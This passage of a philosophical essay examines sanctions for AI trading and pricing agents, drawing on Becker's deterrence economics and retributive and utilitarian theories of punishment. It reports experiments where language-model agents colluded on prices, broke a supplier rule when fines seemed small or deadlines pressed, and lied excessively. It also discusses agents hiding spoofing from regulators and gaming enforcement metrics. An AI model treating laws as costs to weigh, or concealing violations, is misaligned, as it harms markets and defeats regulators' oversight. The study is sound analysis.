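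Incapacitation requires nothing of its target except that someone can reach it. A police officer can take a drunk driver's keys whether or not the driver agrees, and an engineer can switch off a reflex agent as easily as a clever one. Authorities can also restrict software selectively. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list sanctions for AI agents that cooperate at other people's expense. A trading platform could cut an agent's communication channels, remove some of its tools, confine it to a small test market, suspend it or bar it permanently.

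Incapacitation fails when someone else takes the offender's place, as often happens when the police arrest a street dealer. Software is much easier to replace. As Idowu and colleagues point out, a developer whose "Model A" is under sanction can alter it by one per cent and release it as "Model A.1", at almost no cost.

Reform needs a target that can change. In people it usually depends on the offender's understanding, since a drink-driving course does little for someone who won't listen. Engineers can use a training penalty to reform a learning system they can adjust without its cooperation, and the system doesn't have to expect or understand the penalty.

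### Becker's calculation

The economist Gary Becker said he began thinking about crime when he was late for a student's oral exam and had to choose between paying for a car park and parking illegally on the street. He weighed the price of the car park against the likelihood and size of a fine, and parked on the street. In 1968 he published a general theory of crime based on this kind of reasoning. He argued that some people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, not because their basic motives do.

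A simple version of the model shows when spoofing pays. Let *H* be what the trading agent would gain from lawful trading and *G* what it would gain from spoofing. The regulator catches a spoofer with probability *p* and then imposes a sanction *S*. If the agent keeps its gains even when caught, it can expect to make *G* − *pS* from spoofing on average, so spoofing pays whenever

*G* − *pS* > *H*.

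To deter an agent that cares only about its average result, the sanction must therefore exceed (*G* − *H*)/*p*.

Suppose that spoofing brings in 100 and lawful trading 40. If the regulator catches one spoofer in five, the sanction must exceed 60/0.2, or 300. A fine of 100, which equals the whole gain, would leave the agent with an expected 80 from spoofing, still twice what it could make lawfully. If the regulator catches only one in twenty, the sanction must exceed 60/0.05, or 1,200.

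If the formula is right, a government could fight crime more cheaply by employing fewer inspectors and raising fines to compensate, because detection costs money and a higher fine costs very little. But nobody can pay more than they have. If the agent's account holds 500 and the regulator can't reach the firm's other money, no fine will deter the agent unless the chance of detection is above 60/500, or 12 per cent.

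### What deters people

In the simple model, doubling the chance of a sanction has the same effect as doubling its size. Real offenders don't seem to behave this way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters many crimes. Becker already knew that people with experience of the courts commonly believed certainty deters more than severity, and he inferred that offenders must like risk.

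The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime comes largely from changes in policing. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government put a permanent police guard on Jewish institutions throughout the city. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about three quarters on the guarded blocks, but they found no effect even one or two blocks away. The guards were there because of terrorism, so a fall in car theft is unlikely to explain where the government sent them.

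David Lee and Justin McCrary tested the effect of severity by studying young offenders in Florida, who face much harsher sentences from the day they turn eighteen. Becker's model predicts that serious offending should drop abruptly on that birthday, but it fell by only about 2 per cent, which could easily be chance. Severity does have some effect in other cases. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third conviction could mean 25 years to life, and Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that the law reduced felony arrests among people with two strikes by 17 to 20 per cent.

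The difference likely has several causes. Offenders often don't know the penalty, and many expect to get away with the crime. A tenth year in prison is also a long way off for someone deciding whether to steal a car tonight, while a police officer on the corner is an immediate risk. Time in prison doesn't seem to deter people afterwards either, since most comparisons find that people who go to prison reoffend at least as often as similar people who get a lighter sentence.

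### Nerantzi and Sartor's deterrence turn

Nerantzi and Sartor think that some machines make decisions the way Becker's offenders do, though his critics often complain that no person does. Nerantzi and Sartor call such a machine *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the economists' name for an imaginary, perfectly rational person.

Nerantzi and Sartor start from what they call hard AI crimes, acts like the agent's spoofing that would be crimes if a person committed them, but for which no human is culpable. As long as lawyers ask who is to blame, they seem to have to choose between relaxing the requirement of guilt, which most of them regard as fundamental to criminal law, and leaving such acts to civil and administrative sanctions that may be too weak to prevent them. Nerantzi and Sartor propose treating this as a gap in deterrence rather than in blame. They would leave criminal law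 as it is for people and create a separate system of sanctions for machines.

Nerantzi and Sartor accept that using Becker's theory on people is open to serious objections, but they argue that none of these applies to a *machina economica*. People are often irrational, whereas engineers build this machine to choose the best means to its goals. People also have moral rights, and Hegel complained that punishing them purely as a deterrent treats them like dogs threatened with a stick. Nerantzi and Sartor hold that the machine has no such rights. Criminal law also relies on moral persuasion with people, but this doesn't work on the machine, so the best the law can do is change its calculations.

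To qualify, a machine must be able to predict the possible outcomes of its actions and give each a value in a common unit, such as money. Its goals must include making money and avoiding losses, and it must choose the action with the highest expected value. Such a machine could also have generous goals, but Nerantzi and Sartor mostly discuss the purely selfish version, *machina economicissima*, which, like the trading agent, considers only its user's interests.

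In their example, market manipulation earns the agent 10 units and honest trading earns 2. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone detects the manipulation, in which case the agent loses 2 units through damage to its reputation. They then add a sanction of 100 units.

| What the agent does | If detected (0.2) | If undetected (0.8) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulates, with no sanction | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
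| Manipulates, with a sanction of 100 | −92 | 10 | −10.4 |
| Trades honestly | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without the sanction, the agent manipulates the market because manipulation has an expected gain of 9.6, compared with 2 for honest trading. With the sanction, manipulation has an expected loss of 10.4, so the agent trades honestly.

Nerantzi and Sartor base the size of the sanction on the work of the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. In civil law, someone who causes harm usually has to pay for it, and may go ahead if the benefit is greater. A factory might pay for its pollution and keep making a useful product. Posner thought that criminal sanctions should stop the act altogether, and so should exceed both the offender's gain and the victim's loss. But exceeding the gain isn't quite enough. A sanction of 12 would exceed the 10 units that manipulation earns, but would lower the expected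 result only from 9.6 to 7.2. In their example, the sanction has to exceed 38 before honest trading becomes the better choice. If the chance of detection fell to 5 per cent, even their sanction of 100 would fail, because the agent could still expect 4.9 from manipulating.

Nerantzi and Sartor don't want to solve this by making sanctions enormous, because investigators might accuse the wrong agent and because some prohibited acts are justified, as when someone breaks a law to prevent a disaster. A selfish machine can't recognise a justification. They suggest that a very large benefit could serve as an imperfect substitute, since the machine would then accept even a stiff sanction. The substitute is very imperfect because the machine counts only its user's benefits. It would commit a sufficiently profitable fraud and do nothing about a disaster that didn't affect its user.

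They would apply these sanctions only to intentional acts. In Becker's tradition, intention matters because it identifies the acts that a threat can prevent, not because it shows guilt. A threat can prevent planned spoofing because the agent can change its plan. If the agent also had to pay for every loss that other traders happened to suffer, it might stop making trades that are useful to everyone.

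Nerantzi and Sartor say that such a sanction is not, strictly speaking, a punishment, because the machine treats it as a cost to weigh before acting. The agent's users might end up paying it even if they had done nothing wrong, which raises a separate question of fairness. Nerantzi and Sartor would also require firms to give their agents a mechanism for complying with the law. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI Crime* project takes a similar approach, treating AI agents as deterrable but not culpable. It would punish only the people who fail to build in such a mechanism or who delegate to an agent carelessly.

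### Why not simply forbid spoofing?

If engineers can make an agent subtract sanctions from its expected profits, they could presumably prevent it from spoofing at all, which would make the fines unnecessary. Nerantzi and Sartor use the name *machina legalis* for a machine that treats the law as a constraint. Like the selfish machine, it ranks its options by expected profit, but it rejects any that would break the law. They admit it isn't obvious why the firm shouldn't build one. Some writers worry that such a machine would follow a rule even when the result was terrible, but Nerantzi and Sartor point to existing methods for reasoning about exceptions.

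They give three reasons for designing sanctions with the selfish machine in mind anyway. One is that the selfish machine may be simpler to build. A *machina legalis* needs separate ways to maximise profit and check legality, while a *machina economicissima* needs only one calculation.

The selfish machine's advantage in simplicity is smaller than it looks. Before it can subtract the fine for spoofing, it has to recognise which of its plans would count as spoofing, which is all the law-abiding machine has to do. The selfish machine also has to estimate its chance of getting caught. It is simpler only if fines are deducted from the account whose balance it already maximises, so that it can learn from experience which actions are fined.

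Their next reason is that the law doesn't always aim to secure obedience. American law generally allows a firm to break a contract and pay damages if that is more efficient than keeping its promise. A machine ordered never to break a contract couldn't do this, but a selfish machine could weigh civil damages against its gains, just as it weighs criminal sanctions. This is a good reason to let a machine weigh up whether to break a contract, but not whether to engage in spoofing, since Nerantzi and Sartor themselves want the law to eliminate spoofing. They also describe a mixed machine that would suit this purpose better. It would treat the most serious crimes as absolutely forbidden and attach very heavy penalties to lesser ones.

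Whether a selfish machine obeys the law also depends on how vigilant the regulator is. If the regulator's budget falls and *p* falls with it, spoofing can become profitable again. The agent may even find ways to lower *p* itself, because penalties can lead it to hide spoofing as well as to avoid it. The engineers could have the agent assume that it will always get caught, whatever the real chance, but that would more or less forbid spoofing, with the ban written as a penalty.

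The third reason is the most convincing. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, advised lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" does, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Legislators have to write laws for him as well as for people with a conscience. A regulator likewise can't assume that every firm has built a *machina legalis*. Engineers can forbid spoofing in an agent's code, but the regulator doesn't write that code, and some firms will prefer an agent without that prohibition. A fine may still influence such an agent if its calculations include the fine's effect on its profits.

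### What a training penalty does

Engineers who train the agent themselves don't need it to expect anything. Suppose that in a given situation it can place either a fake order or an honest one. It gives each action a score and chooses between them at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5.

The agent happens to place the fake order, and the engineers give it a penalty of −2. The simplest policy-gradient rule, a standard way to train such systems, changes the score of the chosen action by

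learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of the action).

The learning rate determines how large each adjustment is. If it is 0.5, the change is 0.5 × (−2) × 0.5 = −0.5. With two actions, the rule changes the other score by the same amount in the opposite direction. The scores are now −0.5 for the fake order and +0.5 for the honest one, and the probability of a fake order is

exp(−0.5) / (exp(−0.5) + exp(0.5)) ≈ 0.27.

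If the agent places another fake order and receives the same penalty, the probability falls to about 0.08. The agent never needed to know that penalties existed, because the engineers recorded a number and a formula used it to change two others.

Profits also enter the formula as rewards, so a penalty has to outweigh what the act earns. Averaged over many rounds, the rule lowers the fake order's score exactly when *G* − *pS* is less than *H*, which is Becker's condition for deterrence. The agent ends up behaving as a calculating offender would, although it may not have calculated anything. But engineers can record every order in a simulated market, so *p* can be close to 1. If *G* is 100 and *H* is 40, a penalty just above 60 would be enough, while a regulator who catches one spoofer in five needs a fine above 300.

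Chica and colleagues did something like this in a 2024 experiment that Idowu and colleagues describe. Their pricing agents kept running estimates of how profitable each price was, and learned to keep prices high together without communicating. The researchers then penalised an agent whenever it charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as they increased the penalty, and almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

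Unlike a threat, which can prevent an agent's first offence, this rule adjusts only what the agent has tried. An agent that never discovers spoofing in the simulation receives no penalty for it, and may discover it later in a real market. It is also hard to predict exactly what the penalty will discourage. The agent might avoid only the kind of fake order it placed in training, or become reluctant to place large orders at all.

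### Penalties after deployment

Our trading agent keeps learning while it trades, but many deployed systems don't. A language model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which engineers set in training and normally leave unchanged until they release a new version. If a regulator fines the account of a trading agent built on such a model, the weights don't change, so given the same market data, the model will choose a fake order with the same probability as before. Similarly, locking up a man who can't form new memories keeps him off the streets, but he won't remember it as a warning.

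A fined firm can change its model's behaviour by retraining the model, which alters the weights, or by telling it about the fine. A note in the model's instructions or in a memory file becomes part of the text the model works from. The note may change what the model does while it is there, but only if the model responds to it.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a way to run a store of knowledge that many AI agents edit together. Some of the agents remember nothing from one session to the next, so sanctions can't rely on deterrence alone. For these agents, the proposal treats sanctions as containment. Limiting how often an agent can make changes slows down any damage, even if the agent never finds out why it was limited. The sanction also signals to the people who run the agent that they should intervene. Agents that can be deterred can look up the rules and their own sanctions.

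### Fines among language models

Nerantzi and Sartor wrote in 2024 that the agents they described were still rare and mostly confined to laboratories. Many of the agents that firms now use are built on language models, which were trained mainly on human writing and may not weigh gains and losses as a *machina economica* would. Several recent experiments have tested how they respond to sanctions.

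Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had language models run two competing firms that made the same two products. Each firm decided how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. The firms could collude without communicating if each left one product to the other. The researchers ran the market 90 times with no rules, 90 times with a written ban on collusion in the models' instructions, and 90 times with an automatic enforcer. The enforcer issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions from the market.

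Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the runs without rules, 44.4 per cent of those with the ban, and 5.6 per cent of those with the enforcer. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, its average collusion score was higher with the ban than without it. The models' weights never changed, but the models kept notes between rounds, and the enforcer told them their current standing in every round. The threat alone usually wasn't enough, since the enforcer warned, fined or suspended a firm in 81 of its 90 runs.

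These results weaken the objection that engineers could simply forbid the act. A prohibition in a language model's instructions is only one influence on its behaviour, and the instruction to make a profit is another. A separate program that blocked collusive decisions would be closer to a *machina legalis*, but the researchers didn't test one.

The experiment probably overstates what fines alone can achieve. The enforcer's notices also told firms how to recover good standing, guidance that firms under the written ban didn't get in each round. The enforcer looked for collusion largely by measuring how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, and the researchers used the same measures to score the results. The firms may partly have learned to keep those measurements low. Their profits did fall by about 16 per cent compared with the runs without rules, but the fines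 presumably account for some of that.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports much weaker effects in a game where firms set prices. A language model acting as a "Warden" imposed the fines, which generally had only a minor effect on collusion and, with some instructions to the firms, didn't help at all. The fines may have been too small, since they usually came to a few per cent of total profit. Becker's condition, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state it for their own market, is that the expected sanction must be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. A few per cent of total profit will often be too little to meet it. But the two games differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

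An experiment using a public goods game suggests that size doesn't fully explain how language models respond to punishment. In the game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. In one version, players can then pay to penalise each other, typically for contributing too little. When people play, the option to penalise raises contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that language models' contributions instead fell slightly, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whatever the size of the model. The penalties a model received in one round were almost unrelated to those it imposed in the next, so it wasn't retaliating.

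Mistaken accusations make it harder to design a good penalty. Customers sometimes complain about honest merchants, so a marketplace that penalises every complaint will punish some of them. It can avoid this by tolerating a few complaints, but then a calculating merchant can lie just often enough to stay under the limit. Suppose customers complain about 5 per cent of honest sales and 60 per cent of dishonest ones, and the marketplace tolerates complaints about 7.5 per cent of a merchant's sales. A merchant can then lie in about 4.5 per cent of sales without expecting a penalty.

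*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) calculates how much harm such a merchant could do under a reputation system designed to limit it. On the paper's scale, the harm rises from 0.023 to 0.088 when the chance of detecting a lie falls to 30 per cent. When the researchers told a language model to exploit the tolerance, it was far less calculating than a *machina economica* would have been. It lied far too much, at rates of 0.47 to 0.77, and its reputation collapsed in the paper's own system.

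### When a small fine makes things worse

A fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to reduce. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, the number of late parents almost doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had started to see lateness as something they could buy.

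Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models for the same effect. Each model, acting as a company's purchasing assistant, had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked a certificate required by an environmental rule. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, delivered more slowly and offered lower quality. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what the model read about enforcement. A small fine was $2,400 and "unlikely but possible", while a large one was $7,200 and "likely".

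Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so a machine that cared only about money would always break it if there were no fine. If "unlikely but possible" means about a 20 per cent chance of being fined, as the researchers assumed for their analysis, the small fine costs $480 on average, and a fine would have to exceed $12,000 to deter such a machine. At 80 per cent, it would only have to exceed $3,000, so the large fine should work easily.

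Google's Gemini 3 Flash behaved differently. When the rule required the company to use certified suppliers but mentioned no fine, the model complied every time. With the small fine, compliance fell to 34 per cent, and with the large one it returned to 100. Apparently the model simply obeyed the rule when no fine was mentioned, but otherwise worked out whether the fine was worth paying. Compliance by Gemma 4, also from Google, fell from 100 to 48 per cent with the small fine.

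When the small fine was mentioned, five of the twelve models still complied every time, and several others complied only slightly less often. The fine affected more models when the researchers said only that the state had enacted a regulation, not that the company had to follow it. Mentioning the small fine then reduced compliance from 93 to 40 per cent in Kimi K2.5, from 71 to 20 in DeepSeek V3.2 and from 60 to 8 in Grok 4.1 Fast. Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, so small differences mean little, but these are too large to put down to chance. Companies can download and run most of the twelve models themselves, and the strongest commercial systems might respond differently.

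Punishing someone else sometimes raised compliance sharply. With the neutral wording and the small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent when it read that another company had paid a fine, and Gemini's rose from 12 to 80 per cent. The news may have made the penalty seem more likely, as a police officer at the corner does, or it may have shown that other people took the rule seriously.

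A deadline had the opposite effect. When an employee said the order was urgent, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time under the same conditions. The researchers then added an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked. Only Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reached 45 per cent, and DeepSeek stayed at zero.

Okamoto and colleagues advise firms that use models like Gemini and Gemma to leave the size of fines out of their instructions. That would defeat the purpose of a fine for Becker's offender, because he can't be deterred by a penalty he has never heard of.

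## Where desert and control give different verdicts

Whether a punishment is deserved and whether it works are separate questions, but for most crimes the difference matters little in practice. On the ordinary view, a human trader who spoofs the market deserves some punishment, and punishing him probably discourages others. To find out what justifies punishment, philosophers look for cases where it would be deserved or useful, but not both.

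A retributivist punishes only agents who deserve it, and only as much as they deserve. A utilitarian, who holds the purest form of the control-based justification, punishes when doing so produces a greater balance of happiness over suffering than anything else she could do. The trading agent can't respond to moral reasons, so it probably can't deserve anything, and a retributivist would never punish it. Some of the cases below therefore use a more advanced machine that could be to blame.

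### The sheriff and the scapegoat copy

The philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff in a small town who can prevent riots only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. If the riots go ahead, hundreds of people will die. A utilitarian seems committed to saying that the sheriff must frame the man, while a retributivist says he must not, because the man has done nothing to deserve punishment.

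J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, discusses the case in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). Utilitarians usually reply that the truth might come out and destroy people's confidence in the law, which could be even worse than the riots. But McCloskey can add that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out. Smart concedes that with enough such details, a utilitarian has to side with the sheriff. McCloskey had written that Smart was the only utilitarian he knew of who was "happy" to accept this. Smart objects to the word because he isn't happy about it, though he also dislikes the alternative of letting hundreds of people die painfully.

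Smart adds that we would be right to fear a sheriff who could bring himself to frame the man, because someone that tough might also do terrible things for selfish reasons. A utilitarian might therefore prefer sheriffs who are too squeamish to frame anyone. This preference gives innocent people some protection, but only because squeamish sheriffs are usually more useful.

Suppose that one copy of the trading agent has spoofed the market and investors are selling in panic. The engineers have already corrected the fault and overwritten the guilty copy, but investors don't trust a repair they can't see. So the regulator picks a copy that never spoofed, announces that it is the culprit, and deletes it on live television. The panic ends. She has lied to investors and, if the firm didn't agree, destroyed its property. But if the copy can't be harmed, she has done nothing to it comparable to the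 sheriff's killing of the man.

### Can a utilitarian rule out scapegoats?

John Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) defends utilitarians by distinguishing a practice from the acts that fall under it. If a boy asks his father why a certain man is in jail, the father might answer that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father might answer that it protects people so that they can sleep at night. Judges look back at what a particular person did, while legislators look ahead to the effects of the rules they make. A utilitarian can therefore choose the rules for their benefits and still want judges to convict only the guilty. Similarly, someone might defend the rules of chess by saying that they make a good game, but a player can't give that as a reason for moving a bishop like a knight.

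Rawls then asks who would have the power to frame innocent people. He imagines an institution called "telishment", in which senior judges may stage the trial of an innocent man whenever they think it best for society and there is a wave of crimes like the one he is charged with. They must first consult the head of the police, a government minister and some legislators. It is hard to see who could restrain these officials. The public would never know whether a convict was guilty or had been telished, so they wouldn't know whether to feel sorry for him, and they would worry that they might be next.

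Rawls also compares punishment to a price system. The threat of a penalty gives people a reason to avoid some acts, just as a high price gives them a reason not to buy something. Telishment would be like a shop where prices change at random and customers learn the price only after they have agreed to buy.

We can make this comparison more exact with Becker's formula. Suppose the regulator penalises spoofers with probability *p* and honest agents with probability *q*. A spoofer can expect *G* − *pS* and an honest agent *H* − *qS*, so the sanction deters only if

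(*p* − *q*)*S* > *G* − *H*.

If spoofing brings in 100, lawful trading brings in 40 and the regulator catches one spoofer in five, a sanction just above 300 will deter spoofing as long as she never penalises honest agents. If she penalises one honest agent in ten, the sanction must exceed 600. If she penalises honest agents as often as spoofers, no sanction will deter anyone.

This is a good argument against making telishment a regular practice, but a weaker one against a single secret framing, which would hardly change *q*. Rawls would reply that the sheriff's office gives him no authority to make exceptions. But a utilitarian still has to explain why the sheriff should keep to the rules on the one occasion when breaking them would save hundreds of lives. Smart elsewhere called this sort of loyalty to useful rules "rule worship". Rawls claims only that his distinction makes it "much less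 likely" that utilitarians will have to justify injustice.

The rules themselves can also be unjust. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, argues that utilitarians do no better by judging rules instead of acts, and Smart agrees that an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one. After the Norman Conquest of England, for example, if someone killed a Norman and the local people didn't produce the killer, the king could fine the whole district. This rule was public and predictable, so Rawls's objections to telishment don't apply to it. It gave neighbours a strong reason to hand over the killer, but it also punished people who had killed nobody.

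Hart's mixed view protects innocent people better. On this view, the state punishes to prevent crime but may punish only people who break the law. Hart thought fairness required this limit because people should be able to avoid punishment by choosing to obey. His view therefore counts against both the framing and the fine on the district, however well they prevent crime.

Hart didn't make this limit absolute. He allowed that many people might think it right to punish an innocent person in an extreme case, but he said they should do so with a sense of sacrificing an important principle. That sense, he pointed out, would make no sense if the principle were only a means to good results. So on Hart's view the innocent man has a claim against the sheriff even when the sheriff is certain to succeed, though preventing enough deaths might outweigh it.

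It is hard to explain why guilt should make so much difference without appealing to desert. The philosopher Victor Tadros tries to by arguing that wrongdoers have a duty to help protect people from crime, and that the state may punish them to make them fulfil it. Tomlin (2017), in *Innocence Lost*, objects that in extreme circumstances this theory offers no moral distinction between punishing the guilty and punishing the innocent. After all, an innocent person may also have a duty to bear some burden when enough lives depend on it.

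Hart's limit would protect the copy that committed no offense only if we owed it fairness. The innocent man can't plan his life if the sheriff may hang him whatever he does, but the trading agent has no life to plan.

### Four more cases

Kant thought that if the people of an island disbanded and left without executing their last murderer, they would share the guilt for his crime. A utilitarian would see no reason to kill him if he could never hurt anyone again, and might instead leave him alone on the island with plenty of food.

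The islanders may have had a good reason to announce in advance that they would carry out every sentence. Otherwise, someone planning a murder could wait until the last week. But this is a reason to make the threat, and once the last day comes, nobody is left on the island to deter. Deleting a model that has manipulated the market also won't prevent any spoofing if its file is on a disk in a closed firm's basement, it will never run again, and no other agent will learn what happens to it. A retributivist would care about deleting it only if it could deserve punishment.

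Deterring a small offence can require an enormous penalty if the offence is hard to detect. Suppose a train ticket costs £2 and inspectors check only one passenger in 500. To deter a passenger who thinks only about money, the fine must exceed £1,000. Hardly anyone deserves to lose £1,000 for dodging a £2 fare. The legal philosopher Lawrence Alexander treats punishing guilty people out of proportion to their wrongdoing, along with knowingly punishing innocent people to deter others, as the clearest sign of what a theory that ignores desert is missing.

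In a footnote, Rawls gives a utilitarian reason to make the penalties for serious offences higher than those for minor ones. A good system should give offenders a motive to choose the lesser crime, and it should never punish more than it needs to. This reasoning works if all offences are equally easy to detect. But suppose that a thief who breaks into the ticket machine and takes £20 has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, because there is a camera. A fine just above £40 will deter him. A fare dodger who gets caught then pays about 25 times as much as a thief who gets caught. A calculating offender still has more reason to avoid the theft, because the fines average about £20 per theft and only about £2 per dodged fare. The penalties therefore meet both of the utilitarian's aims, even though the lesser offence carries the larger fine.

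A utilitarian can object to the £1,000 fine on practical grounds, because people respond much more to the likelihood of punishment than to its size. This objection is weaker for a machine that calculates its expected profits. If a trading agent gains 1 unit from a minor rule breach and the regulator detects one breach in 10,000, a sanction above 10,000 would deter it, as the formula predicts. Nerantzi and Sartor note that economists who set penalties this way depart from the legal principle that a sanction should reflect how serious the offence is and how much the offender is to blame. The firm that has to pay might object on this principle, even if the machine can't be to blame and so has no such objection available to it.

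Desert and control can also give different verdicts on a dangerous person who hasn't done anything yet. Suppose psychologists test 10,000 men, 100 of whom will otherwise commit a serious assault. The test identifies 80 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495 men. If the state locks up everyone the test flags, it prevents 80 assaults (assuming one for each man) by confining 575 men, most of whom would not have committed one. A retributivist would say none of the 575 deserves punishment, including the 80. A utilitarian would compare the harm of the assaults with the harm of the confinement. She might well release the men, but her reason would be that the test wasn't accurate enough.

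Hardly anyone would hesitate to act on a machine before it did harm. If an agent spoofs whenever engineers run it in a simulated market, they shouldn't wait for it to spoof in a real one before repairing or withdrawing it. They can also run the same copy a thousand times to see how often it offends, which psychologists can't do with a person. A retributivist can accept early repair or withdrawal because neither is a punishment. Most people would also accept quarantining someone who carried a deadly infection, as long as nobody blamed them for being ill.

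Finally, some guilty agents don't respond to any penalty. Suppose an assassin kills for a political cause, expects to die for it and would enjoy being a martyr. An injury during his arrest has left him unable to hurt anyone again, and his followers care as little about threats as he does. A retributivist still thinks he deserves punishment. A utilitarian has no reason to punish him and may have a reason not to, since a martyr would help the cause.

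Punishing someone who can't be deterred may still deter other people. Bentham argued that there was no point in punishing small children or the insane, because threats have no effect on them. Hart called this a spectacular non sequitur. Bentham's argument shows that threatening the insane is useless, not that punishing them is. If courts never excused anyone, sane criminals couldn't hope to escape punishment by pretending to be insane. So a utilitarian could have a reason to punish people who can be neither blamed nor deterred.

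A trading agent built on a language model with fixed weights can be just as unresponsive, unless someone tells it about the fine. If the firm retrains the model because of the fine, the fine has deterred the firm.

| Case | Would punishment be deserved? | Would it be useful? |
|---|---|---|
| The sheriff frames an innocent man | No | Yes, if nobody finds out |
| The regulator deletes an unoffending copy | No | Yes, if nobody finds out |
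| The islanders execute the last murderer | Yes | No |
| Someone deletes an offending model that will never run again | Only if it could be to blame | No |
| A passenger pays over £1,000 for dodging a £2 fare | No, not that much | Yes, if it deters people |
| An agent pays over 10,000 for a breach worth 1 | No | Yes, if mistakes are rare |
| The state locks up a dangerous man who has done nothing | No | Yes, if the prediction is good enough |
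| The firm withdraws an agent that has spoofed only in simulation | No, but this is only repair | Yes |
| A court punishes an assassin whom no penalty can influence | Yes | No |
| The regulator fines a model with fixed weights | Only if it could be to blame | Only through its effect on the firm |

### Sticks, cures and the right to be punished

Utilitarians sometimes give the answer most people want in these cases, but some critics think they give it for the wrong reason. These critics object that even a utilitarian who punishes only the guilty, and punishes them moderately, treats them as things to be managed.

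In the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel objected to the German jurist Feuerbach's view that the state threatens people with punishment and may carry out the threat because the criminal knew about it. Hegel replied that this leaves open what justifies the threat. He compared it to raising a stick at a dog, because a threat uses fear to force people to behave, as if they weren't free to decide for themselves. Hegel thought that a criminal, as a rational being, lays down a rule by his act and accepts it for his own case. The state honours him as rational when it punishes him by that rule, but not when it aims only to deter or reform him, or to make him harmless like a dangerous animal.

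Hegel allowed that the effects of punishment matter when a state is deciding how to punish, provided that the punishment is already just. His objection therefore leaves room for a view like Hart's, on which the state threatens everyone but punishes only those who choose to offend. Unlike a threat to a dog, a law against spoofing can also give a trader a moral reason not to deceive people, with the threat as a backup in case he ignores that reason.

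C. S. Lewis worried more about treatment than about threats. *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* attacks the supposedly merciful idea that we should cure criminals instead of giving them what they deserve. A judge who sentences a thief to two years has to consider what the theft deserves, and any citizen can object that two years is too much. Eighteenth-century English juries refused to convict when they thought the penalties were too harsh. But if the aim is a cure, the thief must stay until he is better, and only experts can say when that is. Lewis thought well-meaning people could be more oppressive than greedy ones, because "those who torment us for our own good will torment us without end".

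England and Wales later tried something similar when, from 2005, courts could sentence people to "imprisonment for public protection". The judge set a minimum term that reflected the offence, and after that the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that he was safe to release. Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it. Some prisoners with minimum terms of less than two years were still in prison more than ten years later.

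A utilitarian would not lock up a shoplifter for life, because the shoplifter's misery would outweigh the value of anything he might steal. So Lewis is wrong if he means control has no limits. But the limit depends on how dangerous someone is and how well the treatment is working, and it may have very little to do with what they did.

Lewis also thought that only desert connects punishment with justice, so that a criminal loses his rights once we stop asking what he deserves. This doesn't follow, because some rights don't depend on desert. A doctor may not operate on a competent adult without consent, whether or not the patient deserves the illness. *Re: Morse and Retribution*, an online commentary on the legal scholar Stephen Morse, similarly argues that hanging an innocent man is wrong because he has a right to autonomy and nobody may use him merely to calm a mob. If that is right, someone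 who rejected desert altogether could still condemn the sheriff.

The American philosopher Herbert Morris went further than Lewis and argued in 1968 that people have a right to be punished. According to *The right to punishment*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, Morris derives this from a more general right to be treated as a person, which he thinks nobody can give up. He compares a system of punishment with a system of therapy. In a system of punishment, the law sets out in advance what will happen to people who break it and lets them choose whether to obey. In a system of therapy, officials see a crime as a symptom, like a cough, so the criminal's choice doesn't matter. They also have no reason to wait for a crime if they can detect the condition earlier.

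Calling punishment a right sounds odd because most prisoners would gladly do without it. A different set of class notes, also called *The Right to Punishment*, raises the question of whether a criminal could waive this right. If waiving it meant avoiding punishment, few people would stay in prison. *Right to Be Punished?*, a paper on Antony Duff's theory of punishment, argues that there is no such right even if the purpose of rights is to protect people's interests.

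Morris's comparison is more convincing as an objection to compulsory treatment. Suppose a thief can choose between two years in prison and a safe pill that removes his desire to steal. If he understands the choice and takes the pill, it is hard to see how the state has failed to respect him. The state would fail to respect him if it hid the pill in his food.

### Why should suffering that helps nobody be good?

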